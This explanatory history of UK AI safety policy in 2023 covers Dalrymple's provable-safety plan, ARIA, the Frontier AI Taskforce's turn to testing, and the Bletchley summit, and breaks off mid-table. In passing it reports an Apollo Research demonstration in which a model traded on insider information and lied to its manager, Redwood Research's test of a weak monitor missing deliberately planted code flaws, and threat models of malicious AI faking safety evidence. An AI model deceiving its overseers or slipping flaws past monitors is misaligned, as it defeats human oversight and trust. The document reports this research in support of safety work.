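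In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple said that people often mistake the world model for a simulator. The model might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but it could not forecast the weather fifteen years ahead. The mistake was natural, since Kolly and Segerie had compared the model to Google Earth and several video games. His clarification makes the project look more manageable, because a model can support such a bound without reproducing every detail, but it does not help much with the harder problem of knowing that the model leaves out nothing important.

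The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a fairly short list of rules could prevent catastrophe without anyone having to formalise human values as a whole. Dalrymple compared this to protecting your ears by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which you can do without knowing anything about music. Kolly and Segerie objected that the AI system would be reshaping the world, so a partial list might become dangerous if people relied on it for decades. Dalrymple told them he was optimistic about finding rules that would hold for a few weeks, until somebody had a better solution. In his 2022 post, however, he had suggested that the main policy might run for "some number of decades", so the objection is much stronger against the original plan than against the version he described to them.

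In the comments on the 2022 post, one person also pointed out that people are bad at judging formal statements, even ones of only a few hundred lines. davidad answered that each of the billions of lines of Google's code had been reviewed by at least three people, and that societies had reduced serious harms by writing increasingly precise laws. Both are reasonable precedents, but programmers and legislators learn a lot from failures after release. The plan would require finding most errors beforehand, which is why the elicitors matter so much.

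Writing the rules would also be a political problem. Kolly and Segerie asked which groups, such as countries, religions, companies and future generations, would count as stakeholders, and how much weight each should have. Somebody would have to answer those questions before the bargaining solver could find a compromise.

The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that software could prove useful limits on what a trained policy would do. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. It is harder to check how a network behaves over a long series of actions in a complicated world, and the existing tools for this worked only in simple settings such as Atari games. The co-authors weren't sure that the tools could improve enough within a few years, and the sceptical reviewer was more doubtful. Dalrymple hoped that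 AI would speed up the search for proofs. He also pointed out that a successful check would apply to the whole network, whereas researchers who try to interpret a network usually understand only parts of it.

Even if all three hypotheses were true, the plan would require the large AI companies to stop building bigger models for at least a year. Kolly and Segerie also thought that any AI system able to write the world model would be past the point at which AI could begin to improve itself, so the work could not safely start without firm international agreements. They called the plan "crazy", but thought the problem was so hard that an unorthodox attempt was better than none. They quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubted the technical ideas but thought Dalrymple unusual in having a plan that might be feasible if those ideas worked. Dalrymple recalled in 2026 that he had allowed five to ten years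 for the plan, while Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, had told him it would take thirty to sixty.

### A roadmap without ARIA

The annex to Kolly and Segerie's post set out how the plan might win support. The table compares its four stages with a review that a co-author posted about two years later. By then, ARIA was funding the work.

| Stage | Timetable | Intended result | The co-author's later assessment |
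|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic research and small demonstrations | Mostly not done, though mathematicians at ARIA were working on the theory |
| 2 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies | No longer meaningful because of ARIA |
| 3 | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | AI companies agree together to invest more in the plan | "Almost here" |
| 4 | By 2029, with planning from 2024 | An international consortium builds the system | International coordination a bigger obstacle than expected |

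Most of the political work came in stage 3, which the annex called "the critical thing". Supporters would need respected people inside the AI companies, introductions to the chief executives and a clear request to put to them. They would also need a position paper with many authors, including "legendary names". Dalrymple thought the plan suited a coalition because its components drew on the strengths of different companies. He compared it to the Apollo programme or the International Space Station rather than the Manhattan Project. He also hoped governments and companies would find it easier to join a project that benefited everyone than to accept a plain slowdown.

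In May 2023, while ARIA was still assembling its first group of directors, Dalrymple and three co-authors published *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*. It did not mention ARIA or any other public research funder. It proposed that volunteers and academics begin by building a simple open-source version and testing it on everyday decisions, such as dividing a city budget or allocating energy. In its smallest form, the world model would be a set of experts' written predictions of what each option would lead to. The reference page *Open Agency Architecture* names another organisation, Atlas Computing, as the plan's intended home. Dalrymple evidently had several routes in mind, and nothing in these documents suggests that he designed the plan for ARIA.

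In the later review, the co-author judged that the plan's non-technical parts were on track but its technical parts were behind. Dalrymple had jumped straight to stage 3 by securing millions of pounds from ARIA and publishing the position paper, whose authors included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Another commenter said they had worked on initiatives like that paper because of Kolly and Segerie's post.

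The verdict on stage 3 was generous. The annex had defined that stage as a joint commitment by AI companies, and neither a public research budget nor a position paper is one. Dalrymple had obtained the famous names and a great deal of credibility, but the annex listed these as preparation for the agreement. He had also got a public agency to pay for the early research, which was not part of the roadmap, so he no longer needed to persuade companies to host it.

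The technical side had fared worse. One proposed demonstration was an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a simple game that would show the method at work, but the co-author could find no public version of it. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy could not work out what the phrase meant, and reported that Kosoy couldn't either. Someone else guessed that it meant testing the whole system in a video game, and later noted that an ARIA funding call had asked for something similar.

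Much earlier, a commenter on the 2022 post had argued that if the central idea worked, there should be a small example showing that it did, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and had this on his list. The co-author admired Dalrymple and had done more than almost anyone to explain the plan, but would not recommend such approaches to policymakers, mainly because there were still no prototypes. If even a supporter wanted a demonstration before taking the plan to government, officials who had never heard of it were unlikely to adopt it from a forum post.

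### ARIA's open call

ARIA could take that risk because it was choosing people who would develop their programmes later. In its first quarterly notes, ARIA said the search for directors had been its main focus since it launched in January 2023. It advertised worldwide, and the first question on the application form was what applicants would do if they could direct up to £50 million towards a "scientific/technical step-change in human progress". Dalrymple had already published a plan that would fit this question, though his application is not public.

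ARIA received nearly 400 applications. It spent over 80 hours reviewing them and 66 hours on interviews, then held a finalist day and chose eight people. If the 80 hours include every reader's time, each application got around twelve minutes on average. That is too short to examine the hypotheses behind the Open Agency Architecture, so any serious technical scrutiny must have come at the interviews or later.

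ARIA had selected its new directors some time before it announced them on 11 September. In an earlier quarterly note, it reported that selection was complete and promised the names for early autumn. The announcement mentioned Dalrymple's Oxford fellowship, Filecoin, the neuroscience project and Twitter, but not his plan. AI safety was also not among the four research areas that ARIA gave as examples of what the new directors might explore. In its note on the following quarter, however, ARIA referred to "certifying the safety of advanced AI systems". Dalrymple links the plan to the job in his CV, where he describes the Open Agency Architecture as the approach that became Safeguarded AI.

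In a 2025 interview with Gilliam, published in *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions*, Gur said he wanted directors to bring ideas that get "spiky reactions", where most experts are unconvinced but a few see great potential. If nobody liked a proposal, he would assume it was probably bad. The reception of Dalrymple's plan closely matches Gur's description of spiky reactions, and Soares's mixed verdict is a good example. But Gur was describing ARIA's general approach and did not say that this was why he hired Dalrymple.

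ARIA may have been judging the person at least as much as the plan. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24*, Clifford recalled saying that the agency would "live or die" by the quality of the people it attracted. Dalrymple had run an international research collaboration, helped invent a successful product, and moved between fields for most of his life. Coe, a commentator on higher education, was reassured that all eight directors had strong credentials. He noted that ARIA had favoured people with achievements both inside and outside universities, and that AI, climate change and food security would be near the top of most lists of threats to humanity.

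### Whether anyone put him forward

No known document shows that anyone at ARIA approached Dalrymple about the job or that anyone recommended him. He does not seem to have published an account of applying, and his CV gives only the year he started. When he looks back on the plan in the 2026 interview, he goes straight from writing it to the research that came out of it. None of the chapter headings in the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025) concerns his recruitment. The published description of The Gradient's *Davidad Dalrymple* (2024) mentions ARIA and its programme, but not how he was hired. He may have told the story in passing in one of these conversations.

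Dalrymple could easily have heard about the vacancy without being approached. Rasool advertised it in *High impact job opportunity at ARIA UK*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. The post, which did not mention Dalrymple, listed AI governance among the areas of interest and pointed to a series of tweets about the job by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks.

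When Clifford became ARIA's chair, he used an issue of his newsletter, *TiB 224*, to ask thousands of readers to suggest people for the future director posts or nominate themselves. The same issue promoted a podcast in which he discussed AI alignment with a DeepMind researcher. So he was interested in Dalrymple's subject and welcomed recommendations before the search began. Somebody may have sent him Dalrymple's name, but the open call drew nearly 400 entries, and Dalrymple could equally have filled in the form like the other applicants, without a private introduction.

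## The Frontier AI Taskforce: who advised it and why it chose testing

While ARIA was still choosing its first programme directors, ministers were setting up a separate AI team inside government. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data and can do many different tasks. By November the team had changed its name twice and become a permanent institute for testing such models, a job ministers had not mentioned in April.

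### From public services to dangerous capabilities

At first, ministers mainly wanted the Taskforce to help Britain build and use foundation models. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the £100 million would go on infrastructure and procurement for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the rate of national productivity growth. The plan included safety largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they distrusted. Clifford, already ARIA's chair, advised Sunak and Donelan on the new body until they found a leader for it.

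Ian Hogarth's term as head of the Taskforce began on 12 June, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The Taskforce's emphasis had changed by then. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, describes safety research in time for an international summit that year as a key focus. AI companies had also promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, partly to help it build better evaluations. Testing was therefore part of the plan nearly three months before ARIA named Dalrymple as a programme director.

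The Taskforce kept its April aims for a while alongside the new one. Hogarth told peers in September that he was addressing security risks first and opportunities later. In November Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that AISI would inherit only the research and evaluations. The Taskforce's original purposes, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability, stayed with DSIT as policy work.

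### Ian Hogarth's case for testing

Hogarth had founded the concert website Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He had also invested in more than 50 AI companies, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*. Talking to the people who ran them made him uneasy, because he learned things about where the world was heading that the public could not see. In April 2023 he warned in the *Financial Times* that a corporate race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, make humanity obsolete or destroy it. So the Taskforce's preference for testing did not come from its chair thinking the danger was small.

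Hogarth explained his reasoning to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He told peers that the computing power that went into a single model had grown 100 million-fold in a decade and might grow another million-fold in the next. Private companies now did most of the leading work and had hired some of the best academics. He contrasted this with the arrival of IVF, when Britain had enough experts in universities and the public sector to decide what limits to set. He wanted to build similar "state capacity" for AI.

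Without it, he argued, the government would have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". His example was GPT-4. OpenAI had made an earnest effort to assess the model and had published a summary of its safety tests, but Hogarth thought the technology was becoming too powerful for that to be enough. He was also worried about models that developers release for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so testing it beforehand is far more useful than testing it a month later.

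The argument that AI companies shouldn't mark their own homework supports having an independent examiner, but it doesn't favour testing over proof. It might even favour proof, since an outsider could check a proof certificate without trusting the company. But in 2023 nobody could have written a useful certificate for GPT-4, whereas an outsider with access to the model could start testing it immediately.

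### The advisory board

The Frontier AI Taskforce named seven members of its advisory board on 7 September. Two were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on deep learning. Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend, and had since co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

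Three members worked in national security. Anne Keast-Butler was director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, had also worked on online harms and crime during his 18 years in the civil service. Alex van Someren was the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and a former investor in technology startups. Hogarth wanted to bring together AI researchers and officials who had spent their careers protecting the country from cyber and biological attacks.

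Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth said he had wanted somebody who knew what it was like to see a patient who had diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. Clifford was vice-chair of the advisory board and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit. Hogarth cited Clifford's appointment as evidence that the government was closely coordinating its work on frontier AI.

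Hogarth described the group's expertise as diverse in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. But Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer who had led the NHS's pandemic testing programme, told him that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She doubted that a team made up only of AI researchers could build effective guardrails. Hogarth asked for patience, since he had been in the job for eleven weeks and would announce more members.

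None of the seven official biographies mentions formal verification or any other proof-based approach to safety. Bengio is the most obvious possible supporter, because he later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple. But that paper appeared eight months after he joined the board, so it can't establish what he had publicly supported by September 2023, let alone what he advised. Christiano's most visible connection was with testing. ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's first partners, was named after his research centre.

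Clifford chaired ARIA, which would announce Dalrymple's appointment four days later, so he probably knew of Dalrymple's work. But ARIA's board stays out of individual programmes, and chairing a funder does not imply endorsing what it funds. The appointments therefore provide no evidence that the Taskforce's advisory board included a public supporter of proof. Neither of the Taskforce's two progress reports describes any advice the advisory board gave, so its influence on the choice of method is unknown.

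### What the Taskforce built in 2023

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to advise Donelan. Hogarth measured progress by the total years his researchers had spent working on frontier AI. The figures below come from his evidence to peers and four progress reports, including Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, and the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

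| Date | Researchers | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | None announced |
| September 2023 | 10 | 50 years | First partnerships announced |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 years | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | More than 20 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Not given | Not given |

The measure counts people's careers rather than what they achieved in government, and a few senior recruits can raise it quickly. Hiring them was hard. Hogarth told peers that some candidates could earn ten times as much in the private sector, and that recruitment had been the Taskforce's main expense so far. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the summit. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on governance,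 and Rumman Chowdhury had recently led a very large public exercise in breaking AI models' safeguards.

Most of the partners studied what models could do or how they might fail. ARC Evals had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to develop tests of models' social effects. One exception was OpenMined, which built software that would let researchers in different organisations share access to data and models.

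Access to models took longer than the announcements implied. In September Hogarth wrote that companies had committed to "deep model access", but the Frontier AI Taskforce was still working with them to secure it at the end of October. Its computing facilities were also unfinished. Number 10's data science team was helping with equipment for the first experiments, and the Taskforce had supported plans for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol where its researchers would eventually be able to run larger experiments.

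The team's immediate goal was to prepare ten-minute demonstrations for the first day of the summit. In one, according to the AI Safety Institute, Apollo Research put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The model knew that insider trading was illegal, but under pressure to improve results, it acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about the information. The Institute's staff later stressed that this single example could not establish how often such behaviour would occur in practice.

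Redwood Research, another partner, had a capable model write code with deliberate security flaws and asked a weaker model to find them. The weaker model missed them about half the time. Dalrymple's plan would avoid relying on such judgement by having a simple program check a proof. The Institute's staff concluded only that monitoring powerful systems would need significant investment.

### Proof and guarantees in the progress reports

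The words "proof" and "guarantee" do not appear in either of the Taskforce's 2023 progress reports. "Verification" appears once, in the description of Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. She specialised in the "evaluation, specification, and verification" of software for systems whose failure could endanger people. Guaranteed safe AI would need similar skills.

The Taskforce instead asked her to lead a collaboration on the risks that frontier AI posed to cybersecurity. For the summit, experts at Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks, such as finding a weakness and removing data, and scored language models on each task against the performance of experts. They judged that current models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The team tested what existing models could do and did not try to prove anything about the models themselves.

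Hogarth came closest to discussing guarantees at the end of the October report, where he quoted a 1955 essay by John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing and nuclear weapons. Von Neumann warned against looking for "automatically safe channels" for technological progress. He wrote that "the only safety possible is relative" and that it depended on using good judgement every day. Hogarth took this as support for gathering empirical evidence about AI.

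The quotation is better evidence of Hogarth's enthusiasm for empirical work than of a rejection of guaranteed safe AI or any other opinion about formal verification. Von Neumann was writing about technology in general, and Hogarth did not mention mathematical proof. Dalrymple's guarantees are also relative, because they depend on a world model.

### Why testing suited the department

The Taskforce seems to have chosen testing because it fitted what the government already had and what it needed by November. No published Taskforce document compares testing with proof, so the published documents don't show that officials weighed the two and rejected proof.

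AI companies had promised the Taskforce access to their models, partly to support evaluations. Testers could start with that access. Anyone trying to prove a model safe would also have needed a way to verify a system far larger and less predictable than any that researchers had verified before.

Hogarth spoke to peers seven weeks before the summit. He said start-ups had taught him that people who try to do everything at once tend to achieve nothing, and that he needed to deliver something concrete. In seven weeks, a team could prepare a convincing demonstration of an AI agent breaking the law. Dalrymple expected his full plan to take years, and his supporters did not yet have a small working example of the whole method.

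Officials also wanted evidence about models already in use or soon to be. Hogarth said the government was receiving briefings about potentially serious increases in some security risks. He reminded peers of WannaCry, a cyber-attack that had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and caused £90 million of damage. GCHQ could not use a method that might make some future system safe to find out whether criminals could carry out a similar attack with GPT-4.

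Testing also gave ministers a clear reason to do the work themselves. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told the Lords committee that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these required very sensitive knowledge and could get private organisations into legal trouble. Ministers would have found it harder to make that case for research on mathematical proof, most of which academics could do openly with a grant.

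The general mood in machine learning may have contributed to the choice of testing. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, told the committee that researchers had spent years trying to get computers to communicate through logic and grammar, and that this had proved impossible. Machine learning, he said, had succeeded by using data and seeing what worked. Lawrence was talking about how to build AI, not how to check it, and it is still possible to prove things about a system that learns from data. But people who had seen logic fail as a way to build AI might well have been reluctant to rely on it for checking AI.

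Ben Brooks, of the AI company Stability AI, told the same hearing that methods for measuring models' reliability were very underdeveloped. Supporters of proof objected, more basically, that even good tests could miss dangerous behaviour. Hogarth's team could accept much of this and still begin with tests, because even imperfect ones would give ministers more information about GPT-4 than they had in June.

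### AISI after the summit

The UK government presented AISI's launch on 2 November as its contribution to an agreement on safety testing that leaders and AI companies had reached that afternoon. Hogarth and the advisory board stayed on. DSIT committed to funding the Institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. Donelan wrote that the Institute's work would move discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical" and towards the scientific and empirical.

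The Institute's early evaluations would cover four areas:

- whether models could help people carry out attacks or other crimes
- their effects on society, including bias and manipulation
- how easily someone could get past their safeguards
- whether they might escape human control

AISI's remit also included research beyond evaluations. In February 2024 it said it planned to study how to draw out models' hidden abilities and get past their safeguards, how to explain what happens inside them, and how to change their behaviour. The last item on its list was "novel approaches to AI alignment", which could include proofs about AI systems, but AISI did not name world models or verifiers.

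Geoffrey Irving, who became a research director that month, had co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove mathematical theorems. Dalrymple was counting on AI to speed up this kind of work. But Irving was better known for debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers, and he had more recently led an alignment team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth mentioned Irving's experience with theorem proving as part of his career history and did not connect it with any project at the Institute.

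By then, AISI had begun testing companies' models before release. In April 2024 its staff tested publicly available models and found that even basic techniques could get past the models' safeguards. The next month they released Inspect, a free software library that lets others run evaluations, and Hogarth described the Institute's goal as measuring risks at the frontier.

He also wrote that many of the risks would come from the circumstances in which people used a model rather than from the model itself, a point that a supporter of guaranteed safe AI could have made. Dalrymple's answer was to build a world model, while AISI's was a programme to make society more resilient.

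The Institute was still reporting on tests later in 2024, when it published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. World models and verifiers do not appear in its founding aims, its February research plans or its progress reports up to May. This doesn't rule out an unpublished project, or one that began in the second half of the year, but AISI did not advertise either approach while it was recruiting researchers. The four progress reports contain no mention of joint work with ARIA, whose name appears only once, in Clifford's biography.

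## What the Bletchley Park summit said about proof and guarantees

The summit of 1–2 November 2023 brought together about 150 representatives of governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the months beforehand, several researchers who favoured mathematical proof had been making their case to governments or the public. The summit's papers contain phrases that resemble the language of guaranteed safe AI, such as "safe by design", "burden of proof" and "proven to be safe". These phrases do not necessarily refer to mathematical proof, because people who want developers to prove that a system is safe often mean only that the developers should have to convince a regulator.

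### The argument that only proof is enough

Eight weeks before the summit, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof was probably the only way to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Max Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Steve Omohundro worked at Beneficial AI Research in California.

They expected future AI systems to equal the best human hackers and to be very good at manipulating people. They also expected some of these systems to be malicious or to work for malicious people. Such an adversary could fake the evidence that a system was safe, or talk its operators into ignoring a warning. But however intelligent it was, it could not prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

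Tegmark and Omohundro next relied on Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that if a statement is true in every situation a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI might well find that way, and a malicious one would then use it.

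They wanted chips that would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met a specification. The computer scientist George Necula had proposed attaching such proofs to programs in 1998. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but never the software that checked the proofs. That software could be very simple, and they cited a proof checker only 300 lines long. If a terrorist group asked an AI system to help it make and spread a deadly virus, the system would not produce a design without a proof that the design was harmless. The DNA synthesis machine would also require a proof, as would the drones meant to spread the virus.

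They thought the inner workings of neural networks looked too messy to verify, so they expected the most powerful verified systems to be ordinary code. Other AI systems would write that code after working out what a trained network had learned. Dalrymple planned instead to keep the network and prove limits on what it would do inside a world model.

The main objection is that a proof covers a formal description, not the physical chips, locks and laboratories being described. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubted that provably safe AI was feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Another researcher quoted there suspected that nobody will be able to prove anything interesting about an extremely complex system.

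Tegmark and Omohundro included the physical problem in their list of research challenges. Somebody would have to calculate how far real hardware could depart from its mathematical description, and design sensors that provably detected every possible kind of tampering. They admitted that some parts of their proposal did not exist yet. Until those parts exist, operators would have to rely on evidence that a chip matches its description, and Tegmark and Omohundro thought a clever adversary could fake such evidence.

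Their use of Gödel's theorem is also less decisive than it looks. Suppose a long random password protects a laboratory door. Nobody can prove that an intruder will never get in, because a lucky guess would work, but even a superhuman intruder may have no practical way of finding the password. A property can therefore lack a proof and still be very hard to violate. A proof could still put an upper limit on the intruder's chances, and they did ask for research on proofs about probabilities.

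They thought a system had to pass evaluations for known risks, but that passing them was not enough to show it was safe.

### What Tegmark and Russell asked governments for

Tegmark was also president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had organised an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments. On 10 September he and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sent Sunak and Donelan a draft declaration and a long list of proposals, which the institute published as *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). Tegmark did not ask the government for mathematical proofs, although he had argued four days earlier that only proof would be enough.

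Instead, he and Aguirre wanted independent auditors to test potentially dangerous systems for harmful capabilities, controllability and ethical alignment, and the government to prohibit the release of any that failed. Companies would need a licence for the largest training runs and would have to show that they had taken the required precautions. The letter also called for new liability rules, limits on open-source models and more public research, perhaps at an international institute like CERN. It listed suggested experts on international institutions, auditing and hardware, with Paul Christiano on the auditing list, but had no list for formal verification.

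Tegmark did not explain the difference. He may have wanted proposals that governments could adopt at once, since even he and Omohundro thought the technology for proofs was not ready. The Future of Life Institute also published a separate policy on safety standards shortly before the summit, but the letter was its direct appeal to the hosts, and a minister who read it would have found a case for audits.

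Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had supporters in both camps. Tegmark and Omohundro credited him with making a strong case for programs that carry their own proofs. In his policy work, he was more concerned with who should have to show that a system was safe. He told US senators in July 2023 that he researched how people could keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

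That autumn Russell and Yoshua Bengio helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The meeting was intended partly to inform talks between governments, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems. Russell added that if they could not, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Both remarks appear in *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter hoped that governments would include the same demand in joint statements.

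Russell has compared this demand with the rules for aircraft and medicines. At a United Nations event in 2024, reported in the ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he said that an aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness before anyone can sell it, and that a new medicine must go through extensive clinical trials. He acknowledged that similar standards would be hard to apply to deep learning systems, because people cannot see how they work.

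A clinical trial tests a drug on a sample of patients. A company that completes one has proved its drug safe in the regulators' sense, but it hasn't proved a theorem about the drug. Tegmark and Omohundro also compared their proposal with drug regulation, but they wanted hardware to check formal proofs automatically, whereas a drug regulator has experts weigh trial results.

*Taking control* (2023), another policy paper from that October, has the same ambiguity. To prevent human extinction from AI, it proposes that companies should have to demonstrate the safety of critical systems through "verifiable criteria" before developing them, instead of regulators having to show that the systems are dangerous. A criterion can be verifiable if an inspector can check it, even without a formal proof.

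### Who attended

The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names organisations but not their representatives. The Future of Life Institute and Berkeley are on it, so Tegmark and Russell could have attended, but the list does not establish that either did. MIT and Omohundro's organisation are not on it. The list also does not show whether the government took up the Future of Life Institute's suggestion that Russell speak on catastrophic accidents.

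ARIA is one of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the list. Its representative could have been Dalrymple or the chief executive, or somebody else. Clifford, its chair, had a separate reason to be there because he was helping to organise the summit.

### What the government published beforehand

The clearest discussion of formal verification is in *Frontier AI*, a background paper that the UK government published on 25 October. It takes up one paragraph in a section on why AI systems are hard to evaluate. *Frontier AI* accepts that formal verification can prove software correct, subject to assumptions, and can prove some AI systems robust to small changes in their input. It expresses doubt that this would ensure good behaviour in general, because a change that people consider unimportant can have a large effect on an AI system, and vice versa.

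Adding the word "not" to a request barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning the same. To prove that a chatbot responds properly to both kinds of change, someone would first have to specify which differences matter. The authors concluded that verification would need better methods for specifying those differences.

This is a fair objection to proofs about a network's inputs and outputs. It applies less directly to Dalrymple's plan, whose specification would describe acceptable effects on the world. But his plan has a similar difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which features of the world to include in the model. The paper's main text does not discuss world models of this kind.

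The paper also acknowledged that evaluations could not cover every vulnerability, and that nobody knew how to draw reliable conclusions about untested cases. So by October 2023 the government had publicly described the weaknesses of both proof and testing, although it did not choose between them. Bengio and Christiano were among the outside reviewers, but the paper does not show which comments they made.

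Two days later, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to nine kinds of safety practice for leading AI companies. The nine include evaluations, security controls, vulnerability reporting and checks on training data, but not formal verification. The guide does recommend "external verification" of companies' risk management, but gives independent audits as an example.

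The most demanding of the nine is responsible capability scaling. A company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, defines warning signs that outsiders could also recognise, and prepares to pause if it reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards. This resembles a safety specification, because people set the limit before they know whether the system meets it. But the company would use tests, forecasts and expert opinion to judge whether it had reached the limit, and the guide warned that no set of predefined tests was likely to detect every risk reliably.

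Seven companies published their safety policies on the same day. In September, the Future of Life Institute had similarly proposed that companies submit their safety plans before the summit, though the government may already have had the idea.

### What participants agreed and what they only discussed

The governments at the summit all endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which uses cautious language. It gives developers of the most powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". A mathematical proof could count as one of these measures, but the declaration does not mention proof, guarantees or the burden of proof.

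On the second day, ten companies and a smaller group of governments agreed on plans to test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out these plans. Britain launched AISI as its contribution. China had endorsed the declaration but was not part of this agreement. *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said complex algorithms could never be exhaustively tested. Supporters of proof start from the same premise, but she concluded that developers must act swiftly when problems appear.

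Participants went further in the closed discussions, which the chairs of the first day's eight roundtables summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the roundtable on what scientists should do. Her summary begins, "Current models are not the answer", and calls for a lot of research on new architectures "engineered to be safe by design". It also recommends learning from safety engineering and adding off switches that nobody can remove.

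Dalrymple could have introduced his programme in almost the same words. But a new architecture could be safer for many reasons, such as being easier to understand or having fewer abilities, and McLean's summary does not mention world models, formal specifications or verifiers. It does include the sentence "The burden of proof on safety should remain with the vendors of AI", but the next sentence gives scientists the job of designing "the tests to demonstrate safety for policymakers", so proof here meant passing tests.

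McLean also emphasised how little anyone knew. When she reported back on a livestream, she spoke of the need for "epistemic modesty", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. In her written summary, she recommends pursuing several kinds of research rather than relying on one. That supports funding work on proofs alongside other approaches, but not favouring it over them.

In the summary of Donelan's roundtable, "secure by design" refers to cybersecurity at AI companies, such as protecting a model from theft. This is different from guaranteeing that a model is safe, since a well-protected model could still behave dangerously.

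The strongest wording is in the UK government's overall summary of the summit, in a list of more ambitious policies for later meetings. One suggestion was that governments might sometimes forbid companies to deploy a model until it was "proven to be safe", and presume until then that it was dangerous. Each model would have to pass through "gates", perhaps only once its capabilities reached a certain level.

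This is close to Russell's position, but the summary does not say who suggested it or what would count as proof. Requiring a mathematical proof would in effect have banned every leading model of 2023, because nobody could supply one. Companies might have been able to comply if governments had accepted good test results and a reasoned argument, which would not have required progress in formal verification.

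Another item on the list is that governments could set standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise", measured in a way others could reproduce. This is closer to the quantitative side of guaranteed safe AI, since Dalrymple also wanted numerical limits on failure. However, he planned to prove those limits within a world model, not estimate them by counting failures.

Participants also discussed an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Taken literally, this was the most demanding safety property in these discussions, because no finite number of successful tests can show that a switch will never fail. The summary includes no method for establishing that a switch is infallible.

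In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable summaries for the second day, 2 November, contain nothing about proof or guarantees. The documents also differed in how much support they had and what they required.

| Document | Whose position it was | What it committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper on frontier AI | Neither government policy nor the reviewers' view | Nothing |
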